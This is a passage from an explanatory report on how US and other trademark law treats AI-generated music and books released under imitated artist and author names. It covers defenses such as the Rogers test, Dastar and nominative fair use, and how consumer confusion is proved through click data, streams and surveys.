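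Liability makes mistaken removals more likely. In the *Cox* case, the US government warned that if providers were liable for every account they had notice of, they would have a strong incentive to cut off customers too readily. Bernstein and colleagues think that concern applies equally to trademarks. A band that loses its page on release day because its name resembles another's has usually agreed to terms that leave it little recourse.

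Even when artists make the decision themselves, requiring approval for every release can also delay their real music, for example when a band's manager is on vacation. Spotify has not explained why it changed the default in Artist Profile Protection, but on its help page it warns artists who use the strict setting that a release they fail to approve may not come out on time.

The argument that prevention would cost too much is weaker. Search engines routinely match similar names, and Spotify's search placed King Lizard Wizard directly under King Gizzard's own page, so its software could already match the two. The expense is in having people decide which similar names are meant to deceive, and a platform could reduce it by first reviewing new accounts or accounts that imitate several artists at once.

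Platforms have better grounds for saying that they don't know who owns a name. No register lists every band and author, and trademark registers omit people like Friedman whose rights come from use. Former members of a band sometimes dispute who may keep its name, and a court may take years to decide. Even artists may not recognize the company named as the source of their own release, so Spotify tells them to check with their distributor before approving it. Amazon took an easier approach by asking Friedman for a registration number, which a clerk can check without judging anyone's reputation, but in doing so it turned away an author with a genuine claim to her name.

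## The view that wider protection would harm speech and honest namesakes

Platforms also mistake honest namesakes for impersonators. Mark S. Zuckerberg, a bankruptcy lawyer in Indianapolis, sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook kept disabling his pages, including business pages he had paid for, for "impersonating a celebrity" (Rogelberg, 2025, *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta*). Meta responded that it knows "there's more than one Mark Zuckerberg in the world" (Davis, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta Keeps Suspending Mark Zuckerberg, Esq., From Facebook*).

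Civil liberties groups and trademark scholars who want protection kept narrow worry about honest namesakes. They can make their case without defending King Lizard Wizard. Many people share a name, and a parody or tribute has to make clear whom it is about. A name holder can file a complaint in a few minutes, and the person complained about can lose a page or a release date before anyone checks the facts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the NO FAKES Act on similar grounds. The same problem occurs with web addresses, where it is called reverse domain name hijacking.

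These critics also worry about lawsuits that the defendant would eventually win. Judges usually need evidence to decide whether confusion is likely, and an artist who is sued may run out of money before that evidence is gathered. The critics therefore consider doctrines that let a judge end a weak case early very important.

### The Rogers test

Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred* is about two fictional Italian cabaret dancers who imitated Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued under the Lanham Act over the use of her name, and in 1989 the Second Circuit ruled against her in *Rogers v. Grimaldi*. Courts that follow the decision take two steps when someone uses a name in an artistic work:

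1. They ask whether the name has any artistic relevance to the work. If it has none, the usual trademark rules apply.
2. If it has some, they ask whether the use explicitly misleads people about the source or content of the work. If it doesn't, the claim fails.

Almost any connection satisfies the first step, so most cases depend on the second, which requires more than likely confusion. The Second Circuit accepted that some people would wrongly think Rogers had been involved in the film, but it considered artistic freedom more important because the title did not state that she was. It contrasted titles like the song "Bette Davis Eyes" with *Jane Fonda's Workout Book*, which identifies Fonda as the person behind the book.

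The Supreme Court's *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023) reviews how other courts used the *Rogers* test. The Ninth Circuit used it to reject the toymaker Mattel's suit over the pop song "Barbie Girl". A New York judge dismissed Louis Vuitton's complaint about a film character who mispronounces the brand of his luggage. Both works referred to a brand without using it to identify who had made the song or film.

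### Jack Daniel's and the dog toy

VIP Products sells Bad Spaniels, a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's bottle. The toy replaces the whiskey label's "Old No. 7" with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". Jack Daniel's demanded in 2014 that VIP stop selling it, and the two companies went to court. The Ninth Circuit held that the toy was an expressive work, so the *Rogers* test applied.

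In June 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the *Rogers* test does not apply when someone uses a mark "as a trademark", meaning to identify the source of their own goods. VIP had said in its complaint that it owned the Bad Spaniels trademark. The Court did not decide whether the test is sound in other cases, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two others, told lower courts to handle it "with care".

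The free-expression group FIRE, thirty trademark professors and a group of First Amendment professors had urged the Court to side with VIP. They got part of what they wanted. Kagan wrote that a parody's message counts when judges assess confusion, because people rarely think a company is mocking its own product. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that giving too much weight to surveys would give rich brands "an effective veto over mockery".

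The trial judge found confusion likely in 2018 but reached the opposite conclusion on the same trial record in January 2025. Venable's *Out of the Doghouse?* (2025) explains how parody changed nearly every factor. Similarity and the whiskey's fame now helped VIP, because a parody has to call the original to mind and the joke depends on the whiskey being famous. On intent, the judge asked whether VIP meant to deceive people, and VIP had meant to amuse them.

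The judge still banned the toy for dilution, reasoning that it tarnished the whiskey's reputation by linking it to dog excrement. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in August 2026 in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties*. Dilution law protects only marks that the general public widely recognizes, and Jack Daniel's had proved this only for its name and the look of its bottle, not for "Old No. 7". Jack Daniel's expert relied on general research about disgust and had not studied the toy. The court added that parody is relevant to dilution but not a complete defense when the parodist uses the joke as a brand.

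People who trust the ordinary confusion test can cite this result, since the judge recognized a joke without any special shortcut. Critics can reply that VIP spent almost twelve years in court before it won on every claim, and that few comedy acts could afford even one year of litigation.

### Titles, teams and a union's tote bags

Since 2023, judges have had to decide whether a name identifies a source before they know whether the *Rogers* test applies. This is often hard with titles. HomeVestors, which buys run-down houses and runs an annual "Ugliest House of the Year" contest, sued over the television show *Ugliest House in America*. In 2025 a Delaware judge held that only a trial could settle whether the title identified the show's source. The trial took place that August, and in January 2026 Law360's *HomeVestors of America, Inc. v. Warner Bros. Discovery, Inc* still listed the verdict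 as pending.

The law firm Covington (2024) criticized an earlier ruling in the same case as inconsistent with *Jack Daniel's*. *HomeVestors opinion shows that post-JDI Rogers v. Grimaldi can’t give security* (2025), by the trademark scholar Rebecca Tushnet, who wrote the First Amendment professors' brief, argues that *Rogers* no longer offers many titles a way to end a lawsuit before trial. Her reason is that a title that describes a show also gives people a reason to watch it, so describing and branding are very difficult to separate.

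Other defendants have still won early. Pepperdine University, whose teams are called the Waves, sued over the Netflix series *Running Point*, about a fictional basketball team called the Los Angeles Waves. A California judge dismissed the case on March 31, 2026, about thirteen months after Pepperdine filed it, because the name identified the team in the story and not the maker of the series. Katten's *The "Rogers" Test Continues to be a Vital Protection for Expressive Works* notes that the university could amend its complaint or appeal. Mondaq reports that the Ninth Circuit also applied *Rogers* in July 2025, to a false endorsement claim by a drag performer whose animated likeness appeared for ten seconds in a Netflix comedy.

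Another California court extended the test to merchandise. Lost International, which has sold surf gear and clothing under the name Mayhem since 1988, tried to stop Lady Gaga from selling tour clothing named after her 2025 album *Mayhem*. According to Weintraub's *Why Lady Gaga Prevailed in the “Mayhem” Trademark Dispute* (2026), Lost argued unsuccessfully that a name on a shirt identifies its seller.

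The Supreme Court pointed out that even when a defendant can't use *Rogers*, judges can dismiss a case at the start if confusion is implausible. But early dismissal is not easy to get. Trader Joe's sued a union of its workers that sells tote bags and other goods to the public, and a trial judge dismissed the suit. The Ninth Circuit revived it in September 2025, holding that it was not one of the rare cases with no plausible confusion, according to IP Update.

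### Band names and bylines

A band's name is one of the clearer source identifiers. *Jack Daniel's* uses the band name the Slants as an example of a name that carries a message and still identifies who is performing. The Ninth Circuit treated the name of Punchbowl News, a political newsletter, the same way in Justia's *Punchbowl, Inc. v. AJ Press, LLC* (2024). The newsletter could not rely on *Rogers* against Punchbowl, an online invitation company, even though the newsletter's name was meant to be expressive. It still won in August 2024 because the two businesses were so different, despite about 100 misdirected messages, according to *Punchbowl, punchback* (2024), on Tushnet's blog. The uploader in case A, who releases songs under a shortened band name, could not argue that the businesses differ, because both sell the same thing to the same listeners.

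The name at the top of the artist page indicates to listeners whose music they are about to hear, so it makes no difference that software composed the songs.

*Rogers* is less certain to protect a byline, because a byline also states a fact about who wrote the text. It would do little for an uploader who used the exact name of an author who had proved secondary meaning. She would already have shown that readers treat her name as a sign of source, and a false byline makes the kind of claim about authorship that the Second Circuit saw in the title of Fonda's book.

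The *Rogers* doctrine matters more for altered names than for exact copies. If a court did apply it to "Frank Gioia" or "King Lizard Wizard", the uploader could argue that using an altered name is not an explicitly false statement about Ted Gioia or King Gizzard. The band would cite the Ninth Circuit's 2018 ruling on greeting cards that used a comedian's catchphrase about a honey badger. Under that ruling, using a mark can be explicitly misleading in itself if the defendant uses it in the same way as its owner, on the same kind of goods. After *Jack Daniel's*, a court probably wouldn't apply *Rogers*, so the band wouldn't need this argument.

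*Rogers* is still most likely to help an imitator when the imitation is in a title. A novel called *The Last Days of King Gizzard* would have a strong defense if the band appeared in the story. A fake memoir whose title nearly matches that of a real memoir might not, because the *Rogers* court made an exception for titles that are confusingly similar to other titles, though the Ninth Circuit has rejected that exception.

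### Dastar and the false byline

An uploader in case B, the generated book under an author's altered name, has another possible defense. Section 43(a) forbids false statements about the "origin" of goods, and in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) the Supreme Court read that word narrowly. Fox had let the copyright in a television series about the Second World War expire. Dastar bought tapes of it, cut them to about half their length and sold the result as its own work without crediting Fox. The Court held that the origin of goods is whoever produced the physical goods for sale, here the videotapes, not whoever created the ideas or expression in them. It reasoned that a broader reading would turn trademark law into a "mutant copyright law" and that people could lose the freedom to copy old works.

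The uploader can argue that a byline is about the words, and that the book's real producer is the uploader or Amazon's printer. One good answer is that Dastar sold someone else's work under its own name, while the uploader does the reverse. The judge in the publishers' suit against Cohere thought this difference decisive. A ban on crediting your own book to Jane Friedman also doesn't stop anyone from copying an old film. In addition, Section 43(a) covers "sponsorship, or approval", which the Supreme Court did not interpret in *Dastar*. In 1992, before *Dastar*, the Second Circuit stopped a company from calling its film *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man*, because King had no part in making it. The company could still say that the film was based on King's short story, because the film drew substantially on the story.

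A false advertising claim is less promising, although the Court left some room for one. A company that had bought the film rights to a novel by "J.T. LeRoy" sued after learning that LeRoy did not exist. In 2006 a New York judge held that *Dastar* also bars false advertising claims about who wrote a book. But LeRoy was invented, so the ruling is of little help in cases where a real author's reputation sells the fake.

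*Dastar* may not apply to songs and e-books, since the Court was writing about physical goods. Hermès argued this before the Second Circuit in its dispute with an artist who sold digital images of furry handbags called MetaBirkins, as The Fashion Law's *Hermès and Rothschild’s MetaBirkins Fight Heads to the Second Circuit* describes. If Hermès is right, the uploader in case A has even weaker arguments.

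### Using a real name to refer to its owner

People often have to use a trademark to talk about its owner, and courts call this nominative fair use. New Kids on the Block sued two newspapers for running telephone polls on readers' favorite member of the band, and in 1992 the Ninth Circuit sided with the newspapers. Under its test, a defendant may use a name if people could not readily identify the owner without it, if the defendant takes no more of the mark than necessary, and if nothing suggests that the owner sponsors or endorses the use. The Second Circuit weighs similar points alongside its usual factors for judging consumer confusion.

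This doctrine protects honest biographers, and it lets a tribute act say whose songs it plays.

Nominative fair use offers little to someone using a near-identical name, because a writer who wants to refer to King Gizzard has no reason to misspell the name or leave part of it out. Critics of wider protection have a stronger case against rules that restrict exact names, which biographers, reviewers and tribute acts regularly need to use. A rule aimed only at altered names on artist pages and bylines would interfere with far fewer people, mostly parodists and namesakes.

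### People who share a name

The Lanham Act gives people a defense for using their individual names in their own businesses, but only "otherwise than as a mark". A plumber called McDonald can put his name on his invoices, but he may not be able to build a chain of restaurants under it. In 1992, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept Joseph Gallo from branding cheese with his surname, which his brothers Ernest and Julio had already made famous for wine.

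Name holders try to get around *Rogers* and *Dastar* by arguing that a byline identifies the source of a book, as a trademark does. If courts accept this, the second Jane Friedman in case D, an honest writer who happens to share the name, would also be using her byline "as a mark" and would lose the statutory defense. She would then depend on a judge to find confusion unlikely or to order a compromise like the one that let the Sleekcraft builder keep his name.

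In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the equivalent defense depends instead on whether the person follows honest business practices. It has covered only human beings, not companies, since 2016 in the EU and 2019 in the UK. That rule suits the second Friedman better, and an uploader with an invented pen name could not use it.

The U.S. Supreme Court discussed shared names in *Vidal v. Elster* (2024). Steve Elster wanted to register the phrase "Trump too small" for T-shirts, and the trademark office refused because the Lanham Act forbids registering a name that identifies a living person without that person's consent. All nine justices held that the ban does not violate the First Amendment, although they disagreed on the reasoning, according to SCOTUSblog's *Vidal v. Elster*. Elster could still sell the shirts, but he could not register the phrase as a trademark.

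In *Vidal v. Elster*, the Supreme Court also drew on the common law to explain the ban on registering another living person's name as a trademark without their consent. Under the common law, a person could have a trademark containing their own name but could not use it to stop someone else with the same name from using that name. The registration ban helps the real Jane Friedman, because an impostor would need her consent to register her name for books. The common-law rule protects anyone else named Jane Friedman who wants to use their own name.

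A famous person doesn't always win a dispute over a similar name. The Australian fashion designer Katie Taylor, born Katie Perry, applied in September 2008 to register "Katie Perry" for clothing. The singer Katy Perry's side later persuaded an appeal court to order its cancellation. In March 2026 a majority of the High Court of Australia ruled for the designer in *Katie Jane Taylor v Killer Queen LLC & Ors* (2026). Webb, Eadie and colleagues (2026), in *The one that got away*, take the decision to mean that a star's personal fame does not automatically give them a trademark reputation for every kind of goods. Software that compared only spellings would have flagged the designer as the impostor, even though she was using her birth name.

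### A parody, a tribute and an imitation

The defenses apply differently to three versions of case A. In the first, the uploader labels the songs as parody. The label gives only limited help, because *Jack Daniel's* requires a contrast that makes the joke clear, and a listener who hears a track in an automatic playlist may never see the label. VIP's toy had a disclaimer on its tag, and the judge still found confusion likely in 2018. If the songs play the band's style straight, a court could easily decide that the label was an excuse, as one did with John Zuccarini's late-night protest pages. The comedy act in case D is much safer because the joke is in the name itself. It also faces little risk under dilution law unless the band is a household name.

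A tribute act is a harder case. An act that called itself the Gizzard Tribute Band and named the real group in its description would probably qualify for nominative fair use, but one that called itself King Lizard Wizard and mentioned the tribute only at the bottom of the page probably would not. Al Jardine, a founding member of the Beach Boys, lost a similar case in 2003 after touring as the Beach Boys Family & Friends. His posters showed "Beach Boys" more prominently than "Family & Friends", and some concert promoters and fans did not know which band they were getting. A stranger using a music generator is unlikely to succeed with a similar use of a band's name when a former member could not.

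The third version is the original case A, in which nothing indicates to listeners that the songs aren't the band's. None of these doctrines helps that uploader, because the name isn't the uploader's own and is used to identify a source, not to refer to someone else or make a joke. Defenders of stronger enforcement can fairly say that current law already distinguishes this uploader from the parodist and the namesake, so acting against the uploader need not endanger the other two.

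They can add that people who imitate names in bulk rarely seem to raise these defenses. Nobody appears to have defended King Lizard Wizard as a joke or a tribute. The people behind the Athene app ignored the lawsuit, and the registrant of lmagination.com never answered the complaint. But silence is weak evidence, because an honest hobbyist who couldn't pay a lawyer would also stay silent. Courts also make more mistakes when they hear only one side. In the Athene case, for example, the magistrate judge recommended about twenty times the damages that the law allowed.

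The reply is also about courts, and most of these disputes never reach one. A platform reviewer handling a complaint about a name does not apply *Rogers* or look for a contrast that makes the joke clear. For namesakes, a simple identity check would prevent most mistakes. The second Jane Friedman could send in a driver's license, as she might to a domain panel, and so could Mark S. Zuckerberg. A parodist has no such document and must persuade the reviewer that listeners will get the joke.

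## What evidence of consumer confusion a case needs

An uploader who can't claim parody or use of their own name can still argue that nobody was fooled. The name holder then needs evidence about listeners or readers, because a judge has to decide how people would respond to the two names, unlike a domain panel, which compares the names themselves. Messages from mistaken fans, platform data and surveys can all help.

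### Who has to be mistaken

A case must show that many people are likely to be confused, but not that anyone actually has been. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Trademark Surveys* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual question as whether a substantial proportion of consumers are likely to believe that one party's goods come from the other or have some relationship with it. Courts also refer to an "appreciable number" of people, but neither phrase specifies a percentage.

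A case needs evidence of confusion among likely buyers. In case A, where the songs appeared under a shortened band name, the likely buyers are people who stream this kind of music, a group larger than the band's fans but much smaller than the public. Surveying only devoted fans would understate the confusion because few of them would be fooled, and surveying the whole country would understate it because few people would have heard of the band.

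Mistakes about who made or approved the songs count, but so does initial-interest confusion, as the Tenth Circuit explained in *1-800 Contacts, Inc. v. Lens.com* (2013). In this kind of confusion, listeners choose the fake because of its name but realize the mistake before they buy. The theory suits streaming fairly well because Spotify counts a play after thirty seconds, whether or not the listener then realizes the mistake.

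Reverse confusion happens when a newcomer is so much more visible than the original that people take the original for the copy. It usually involves a large company and a small one, but an uploader with two hundred AI-generated tracks could also cause it for a folk duo like Makeshift Hammer. Someone who heard the generated songs first might assume that AI had made the duo's songs too.

### Messages, orders and intent

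Judges give weight to people who made the mistake without being prompted, such as a fan who emails a band to complain about an impersonator's single, or a reader who buys a fake book and posts a bad review on the real author's page. The weight depends on how much detail the evidence gives. A customer once called Lens.com to cancel an order, apparently because she had just realized that it wasn't its competitor 1-800 Contacts. The Tenth Circuit gave this little weight, partly because the record didn't show how she had found Lens.com. A fan's message is therefore better evidence if it explains how they found the song, as in "I searched for you and this came up, is it yours?", than if it only complains about the music.

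A few such messages count for more when other evidence supports them. Rosetta Stone, which sells language-learning software, sued Google over advertisements that used its name. The trial judge set aside the testimony of five confused customers because there had been more than 100,000 chances for confusion over six years. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, agreed that five would have been too few on their own. But Rosetta Stone also had 262 customer complaints, Google's own studies, a survey, and testimony from Google's trademark lawyers, who could not tell some of the links apart. The appeals court thought the judge should have considered all the evidence together.

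Proof that the uploader intended to deceive can make up for some missing evidence of confusion, but proof that the uploader wanted attention is not enough. The Accident Law Group, an Arizona injury firm, deliberately paid Google to show its ads to people who searched for a larger competitor, Lerner & Rowe. It still won in court, because the law allows a business to offer itself as an alternative. King Lizard Wizard could hardly be called an alternative, because it carried a false composer credit.

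An expert can also testify about how alike two names look or sound. This testimony adds little when the names are in plain English and the judge can compare them unaided. It adds more when the resemblance depends on something a judge might overlook, such as how "Friedrnan" can look like "Friedman" on a phone.

### What the click data showed

Online sellers have records that were unavailable in older trademark cases, and two appeals courts have used such records to reject claims. Both cases concerned keyword advertising, in which a company pays a search engine to show its advertisement when someone searches for a chosen term.

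Lens.com had bid on nine terms close to "1800CONTACTS", including six typing errors such as "800comtacts.com" and "800conyacts.com". Over eight months, its advertisements appeared 1,626 times for these terms, and users clicked on 25 of them, or 1.5%. Some of those users may have known that they were visiting a competitor, so the court treated 1.5% as the upper limit on confusion and held that it was too low to support the claim.

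The larger set of numbers comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Lerner & Rowe PC v. Brown Engstrand & Shely LLC* (2024). Between 2017 and 2021, searches for Lerner & Rowe produced an advertisement for the defendant, the Accident Law Group, 109,322 times. Users clicked on it 7,452 times (6.8%), and 236 callers mentioned Lerner & Rowe when the Accident Law Group asked how they had found its number. The trial judge considered most of the call notes too ambiguous to rely on. One that read "Google. Thought we were L&R" was fairly clear, but other callers had mentioned Lerner & Rowe because it had referred them. Even when the appeals court counted all 236 callers as confused, they amounted to only 0.2% of the times the advertisement appeared.

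Judge de Alba wrote that evidence of actual confusion usually offers "a numerator with no denominator", but here the court had both. Lerner & Rowe had commissioned no survey, and its opponent's survey put confusion between 0% and 3%. The court therefore weighed the 236 calls heavily against Lerner & Rowe, which had offered them as evidence. The firm might have done better on this factor with no evidence of actual confusion, because courts know that confused customers are hard to find and usually don't hold the lack of such evidence against a plaintiff.

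The 0.2% figure is inexact because the court counted everyone who scrolled past the advertisement as not confused, when some may have been. The 236 callers were 3.2% of the people who clicked, which is about fifteen times as high but still low. However, Tushnet (2013), in *Initial interest confusion is dead, long live IIC?*, notes that clicks set only an upper bound on confusion and that click rates are always low. Almost any advertiser could therefore pass a test based on click rates, including one that had misled most of the people who noticed its advertisement.

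Neither case helps an uploader much, because the advertisements at issue carried the advertiser's own name. The Tenth Circuit relied on this, reasoning that people don't assume a clearly labeled link to "Lens.com" belongs to 1-800 Contacts. But it let a claim go forward over Lens.com's failure to stop a marketing partner that had put a variation of "1800CONTACTS" in the text of an advertisement. A fake artist page resembles that advertisement, because it is labeled with the imitated name.

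Labels also helped Peloton, the exercise bike company, when World Champ Tech, maker of the phone app Bike+, sued it for using the same name. The Ninth Circuit (2025) noted that Apple's App Store displays an app's maker and that downloading an app takes several steps. A streaming service, by contrast, shows the act's name and starts playing at a tap.

### Counting streams

The closest equivalent to a click rate would be the percentage of people who played the fake, out of everyone who searched for the real band and saw the fake in the results. Like a click rate, it would set an upper limit on confusion, because some people would have played an obvious imitation out of curiosity. What listeners did next would narrow the estimate. Someone who switched to the real band's page after forty seconds had probably noticed the mistake, while someone who saved the track alongside the band's own albums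 probably hadn't. Only the platform has this data, so the band would need a subpoena or the platform's cooperation.

Public play counts are a poor substitute for detailed play records because they include plays that no one chose. Suppose a fake track has 32,000 plays and 60 fans write to the band believing the track is genuine. That is 0.19% of plays, about the rate that defeated Lerner & Rowe's claim. Now suppose the records show that 20,000 of the plays came from bots that play a track repeatedly to collect royalties, and another 8,000 came from an automatic playlist. People chose the track in only 4,000 plays, and the 60 messages are 1.5% of those.

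Bot plays make the confusion rate look smaller, so an uploader who bought fake plays would benefit from them in court unless the judge excluded them. Playlist plays are harder to classify. The listener didn't choose the song, so the name can't have drawn them to it, but a fan who heard King Lizard Wizard in Release Radar may well have mistaken it for the real band. A court that counts those plays as chances for confusion should also ask what listeners believed, which requires a survey.

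The 60 messages are also a minimum measure of confusion, because listeners who never discovered the mistake would not have complained.

### How a confusion survey works

Two survey formats dominate, and each is named after a dispute over near-identical names. In *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* (1976), the maker of Eveready batteries sued a company that sold lamps and bulbs as Ever-Ready. Interviewers showed people the defendant's product by itself and asked who put it out, why they thought so, and what else the same company sold. In *SquirtCo v. Seven-Up* (1980), the owner of the soft drink Squirt sued over a drink called Quirst. People heard advertisements for both drinks, and interviewers then asked whether the same company or different companies made them.

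An Eveready survey relies on respondents to remember the real name, while a Squirt survey shows them both names. Expert witnesses still use both kinds of survey. The National Law Review describes an Eveready survey about thevoiceofamerica.com, a private website whose address differs by one word from the name of the US government's broadcaster. The respondents were adults who had visited a website for political or economic news in the past month. Some saw the site unchanged and others saw it under a different name, but none saw the broadcaster's own site.

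The Eveready format works badly for little-known name holders. In *When to Conduct an Eveready Survey*, Isaacson and Botner (2021) found that it can detect confusion with a name few people list unprompted, as long as enough people recognize the name when they see it. If few do, they call the result "a foregone conclusion", because respondents can't mistake an act for a band they have never heard of. Another expert, Hal Poret, had argued from tests of brands such as Fanta and Kix that a name need not be well known at all. Judges have not been consistent. One praised an Eveready survey in a dispute between the hair products Miss Jessie's and Aunt Jackie's, while another rejected the format for Kreation, a Los Angeles restaurant business that had sued Creation Grill.

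Makeshift Hammer would therefore need a Squirt survey, which is fair only if people see the two names together in real life. They often do on a search page, as King Gizzard's fans did. When a track comes up in a playlist without the other act, the Eveready format is closer to the listener's experience, but it would probably find no confusion for a duo as little known as Makeshift Hammer.

Either survey format needs a control group. Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) explain in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter in the manual on scientific evidence that American judges use, that some respondents guess, some want to please, and some hold beliefs that the defendant did nothing to create. The expert therefore randomly assigns people to see either the disputed item or a version without the disputed feature, asks both groups the same questions, and subtracts the control group's rate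 of confusion from the test group's. In a 2009 suit by CytoSport, which makes nutrition drinks, 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group gave answers that counted as confusion. The net figure was 25.4%, so about half of the apparent confusion was unrelated to the disputed feature.

The control should keep everything about the original except the disputed feature. It also has to be about as appealing, which is why a court in a dispute over a Baltimore football team called the Colts considered "Baltimore Horses" a poor comparison. If the control is also confusing, subtracting its confusion rate removes real confusion along with the noise.

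### A survey for case A

In this invented example, an expert hired by the band in case A recruits 400 people who have streamed psychedelic rock in the past month and randomly splits them into two groups of 200. The test group sees the fake artist page, hears part of a song, and answers "Who, if anyone, do you think made this music?" The control group sees the same page and hears the same song, but the act is called Copper Heron Parade.

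In the test group, 62 people (31%) name the real band. In the control group, 18 people (9%) do, presumably because the song sounds like the band. A style isn't a trademark, so those answers shouldn't count. The net result is 31% − 9% = 22%.

A different sample of 400 people would have produced a slightly different result. The standard error of the difference is √(0.31 × 0.69/200 + 0.09 × 0.91/200), or about 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7.5 points, so the true difference is probably between about 14.5 and 29.5 points.

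Lawyers commonly read a net result of 15% or more as helping the claimant and one below 10% as hurting. These conventions come from past cases, and a judge can depart from them when the other factors strongly favor one side. The band's result would be good evidence, since even the low end of its range is close to 15%. With only 100 people in each group, the same percentages would give a range from 11% to 33%, which the uploader's lawyer could attack more easily.

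| Case | What the figure measures | Result | How the court used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone v. Google | Survey, net of control | 17% | Helped the claimant get a trial |
| Henri's Food v. Kraft | Survey | 7.6% | Weighed against infringement |
| Lerner & Rowe | Defendant's survey | 0–3% | Weighed against infringement |
| Universal Money Centers v. AT&T | Rate of actual confusion | 2.6% | Too small to matter |
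| Lens.com | Clicks, as a ceiling | 1.5% | Too small to support the claim |
| Lerner & Rowe | Callers who named the competitor | 0.2% | Weighed heavily against infringement |

Much of the dispute over a survey is about how the expert classified the answers. When Coca-Cola sued Tropicana over an orange juice commercial, Coca-Cola's expert reported that 43% of respondents thought it portrayed the juice as fresh-squeezed. The judge read the answers and counted no more than 15%. Suppose 12 of the 62 people counted as confused in the band's survey had written something like "an AI rip-off of King Gizzard". They named the band but weren't confused, so excluding them from the count lowers the test group's confusion rate to 25% and the net rate to 16%.

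The choice of control can matter just as much. The uploader would say Copper Heron Parade is too different, and any act with a wizard in its name would make people think of this band. The expert could add another control group that hears the song under a name like Desert Wizard. If 30 of those 200 people (15%) named the real band, the net result against this control would be 16%. Diamond and colleagues approve of using more than one control when it isn't clear which feature is causing the response.

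Online panels make surveys much cheaper but let in inattentive people and bots. Experts screen them out by, for instance, discarding anyone who claims to have bought an invented product or who explains an answer with gibberish. One judge questioned a survey whose expert had kept replies such as "cool" and "LOL". The wording of questions also affects the results. Offering an explicit "don't know" option commonly raises the share of people who give that answer by 20% to 25%, and asking which company put something out excludes an individual musician as an answer.

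Such mistakes are common enough that hiring an expert is risky. According to Dorsey, a law firm that conducts consumer surveys and has built software to analyze them, courts criticized or excluded such surveys in about a third of the decisions since 2022 that discuss them.

Even a careful survey usually counts a guess the same as a firm belief. Beebe and three co-authors tested the leading survey formats in experiments and found that they hide how sure people are of their answers. This matters more for books than for songs, because someone who is 40% sure that "Frank Gioia" is Ted Gioia may check before paying for a book, while a subscriber who is 40% sure of a band's identity will press play.

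In case B, where a generated book is sold under an altered version of an author's name, the author may need a separate survey to show that readers link her name with one source. Warner Bros. offered such a survey in 2012 against the studio Global Asylum, whose film had "Hobbits" in its title. Nearly half of the respondents associated "Hobbit" with a single source. A well-documented career can take the place of this kind of survey. In England a party needs the court's permission to rely on a survey, and since 2012 the Court of Appeal has told judges to refuse permission unless the survey is likely to be of real value. A claimant there depends more on the judge's impression and on witnesses who were misled.

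### Many fakes, each online for a few weeks

A survey of consumer confusion assumes that one product stays on sale long enough to test, but an AI-generated fake may be gone, with another in its place, before the survey is ready. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Rewriting the Rules for Creating and Protecting Trademarks* (2026), by the trademark lawyer Barry Greenbaum, reports that brand owners have begun to track patterns across platforms because following individual listings no longer works.

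Surveying every variation would be very expensive, but a random sample could represent them all. Suppose one uploader has published 40 books under versions of an author's name. An expert draws eight at random and tests each on 100 people, with another 100 as its control group. The eight net confusion rates are 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 23, 28 and 30%. They average 21%, which estimates the rate for all 40 books to within about 5 points. This takes 1,600 respondents instead of 8,000, though even 1,600 is too many for most authors to pay for.

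The sample has to be random, or the uploader will say the author picked the worst eight. If the set mixes misspellings with names that add a word, the expert should sample each type separately, since one may confuse people much more than the other. The Tenth Circuit offers some support for pooling, because it added up the clicks from all nine of Lens.com's terms and didn't ask for a separate rate for each misspelling.

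A name holder can pool survey evidence only across fakes of its own name. If an uploader imitates fifty bands once each, each band has only one fake and can't use another band's survey. But every band can cite the pattern of imitation as evidence of intent. This is also the only proof most name holders can afford, and it will often be enough against an uploader who never answers the complaint, because a court then normally accepts liability on the facts alleged.

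Judges sometimes hold a lack of confused customers against a claimant who had years to find some. Their absence is also weaker evidence when the impersonator was online only briefly. King Lizard Wizard was on Spotify for a few weeks, so the band it imitated could fairly say that there had been no time for complaints to accumulate.

### Machines as survey respondents

If real respondents are too expensive, a language model can answer the questions instead, producing what researchers call synthetic, or "silicon", samples. *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study*, from Research Live, describes work by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which models came close to people's stated willingness to buy across 57 surveys about personal care products. The models answered in ordinary words, which software converted into ratings. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology,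 reports on a study in *Nature* that found GPT-4 and similar models surprisingly good at predicting the results of social science experiments, but warns that simulated people can't directly replace real ones.

Other results are less encouraging. Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*, reviewed comparisons of language models' answers with human ones and found that the match varied considerably by field. *Large Language Models for Market Research* describes a significant gap between the two kinds of answers and proposes combining them.

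Language models are probably poor substitutes for survey respondents when the names are nearly identical. A confusion survey measures what ordinary people half remember, but a model trained on many interviews with King Gizzard would remember far more than they do. It may also know nothing about Makeshift Hammer. A person glancing at a phone sees "Friedrnan" as "Friedman", but a model that receives the name as text gets the "r" and the "n" as separate letters. Judges would also have reason to object, since Diamond and colleagues want experts to keep bots out of their samples.

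In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest the smaller role that the title describes. Before paying for human respondents, an author with forty imitations could use a model to find confusing wording in a questionnaire, or to get a rough idea of which types of alteration differ enough to sample separately.

Bartholomew, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A New Addition to the Trademark Litigator's Tool Kit*, propose measuring similarity with brain scans instead of asking people's opinions. The more alike two images are, the less the brain responds to the second. This method would avoid leading questions, but it would not measure who people think made a song, and it would give the maximum similarity score to two artists who innocently share a name.

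### The trademark association's study of AI

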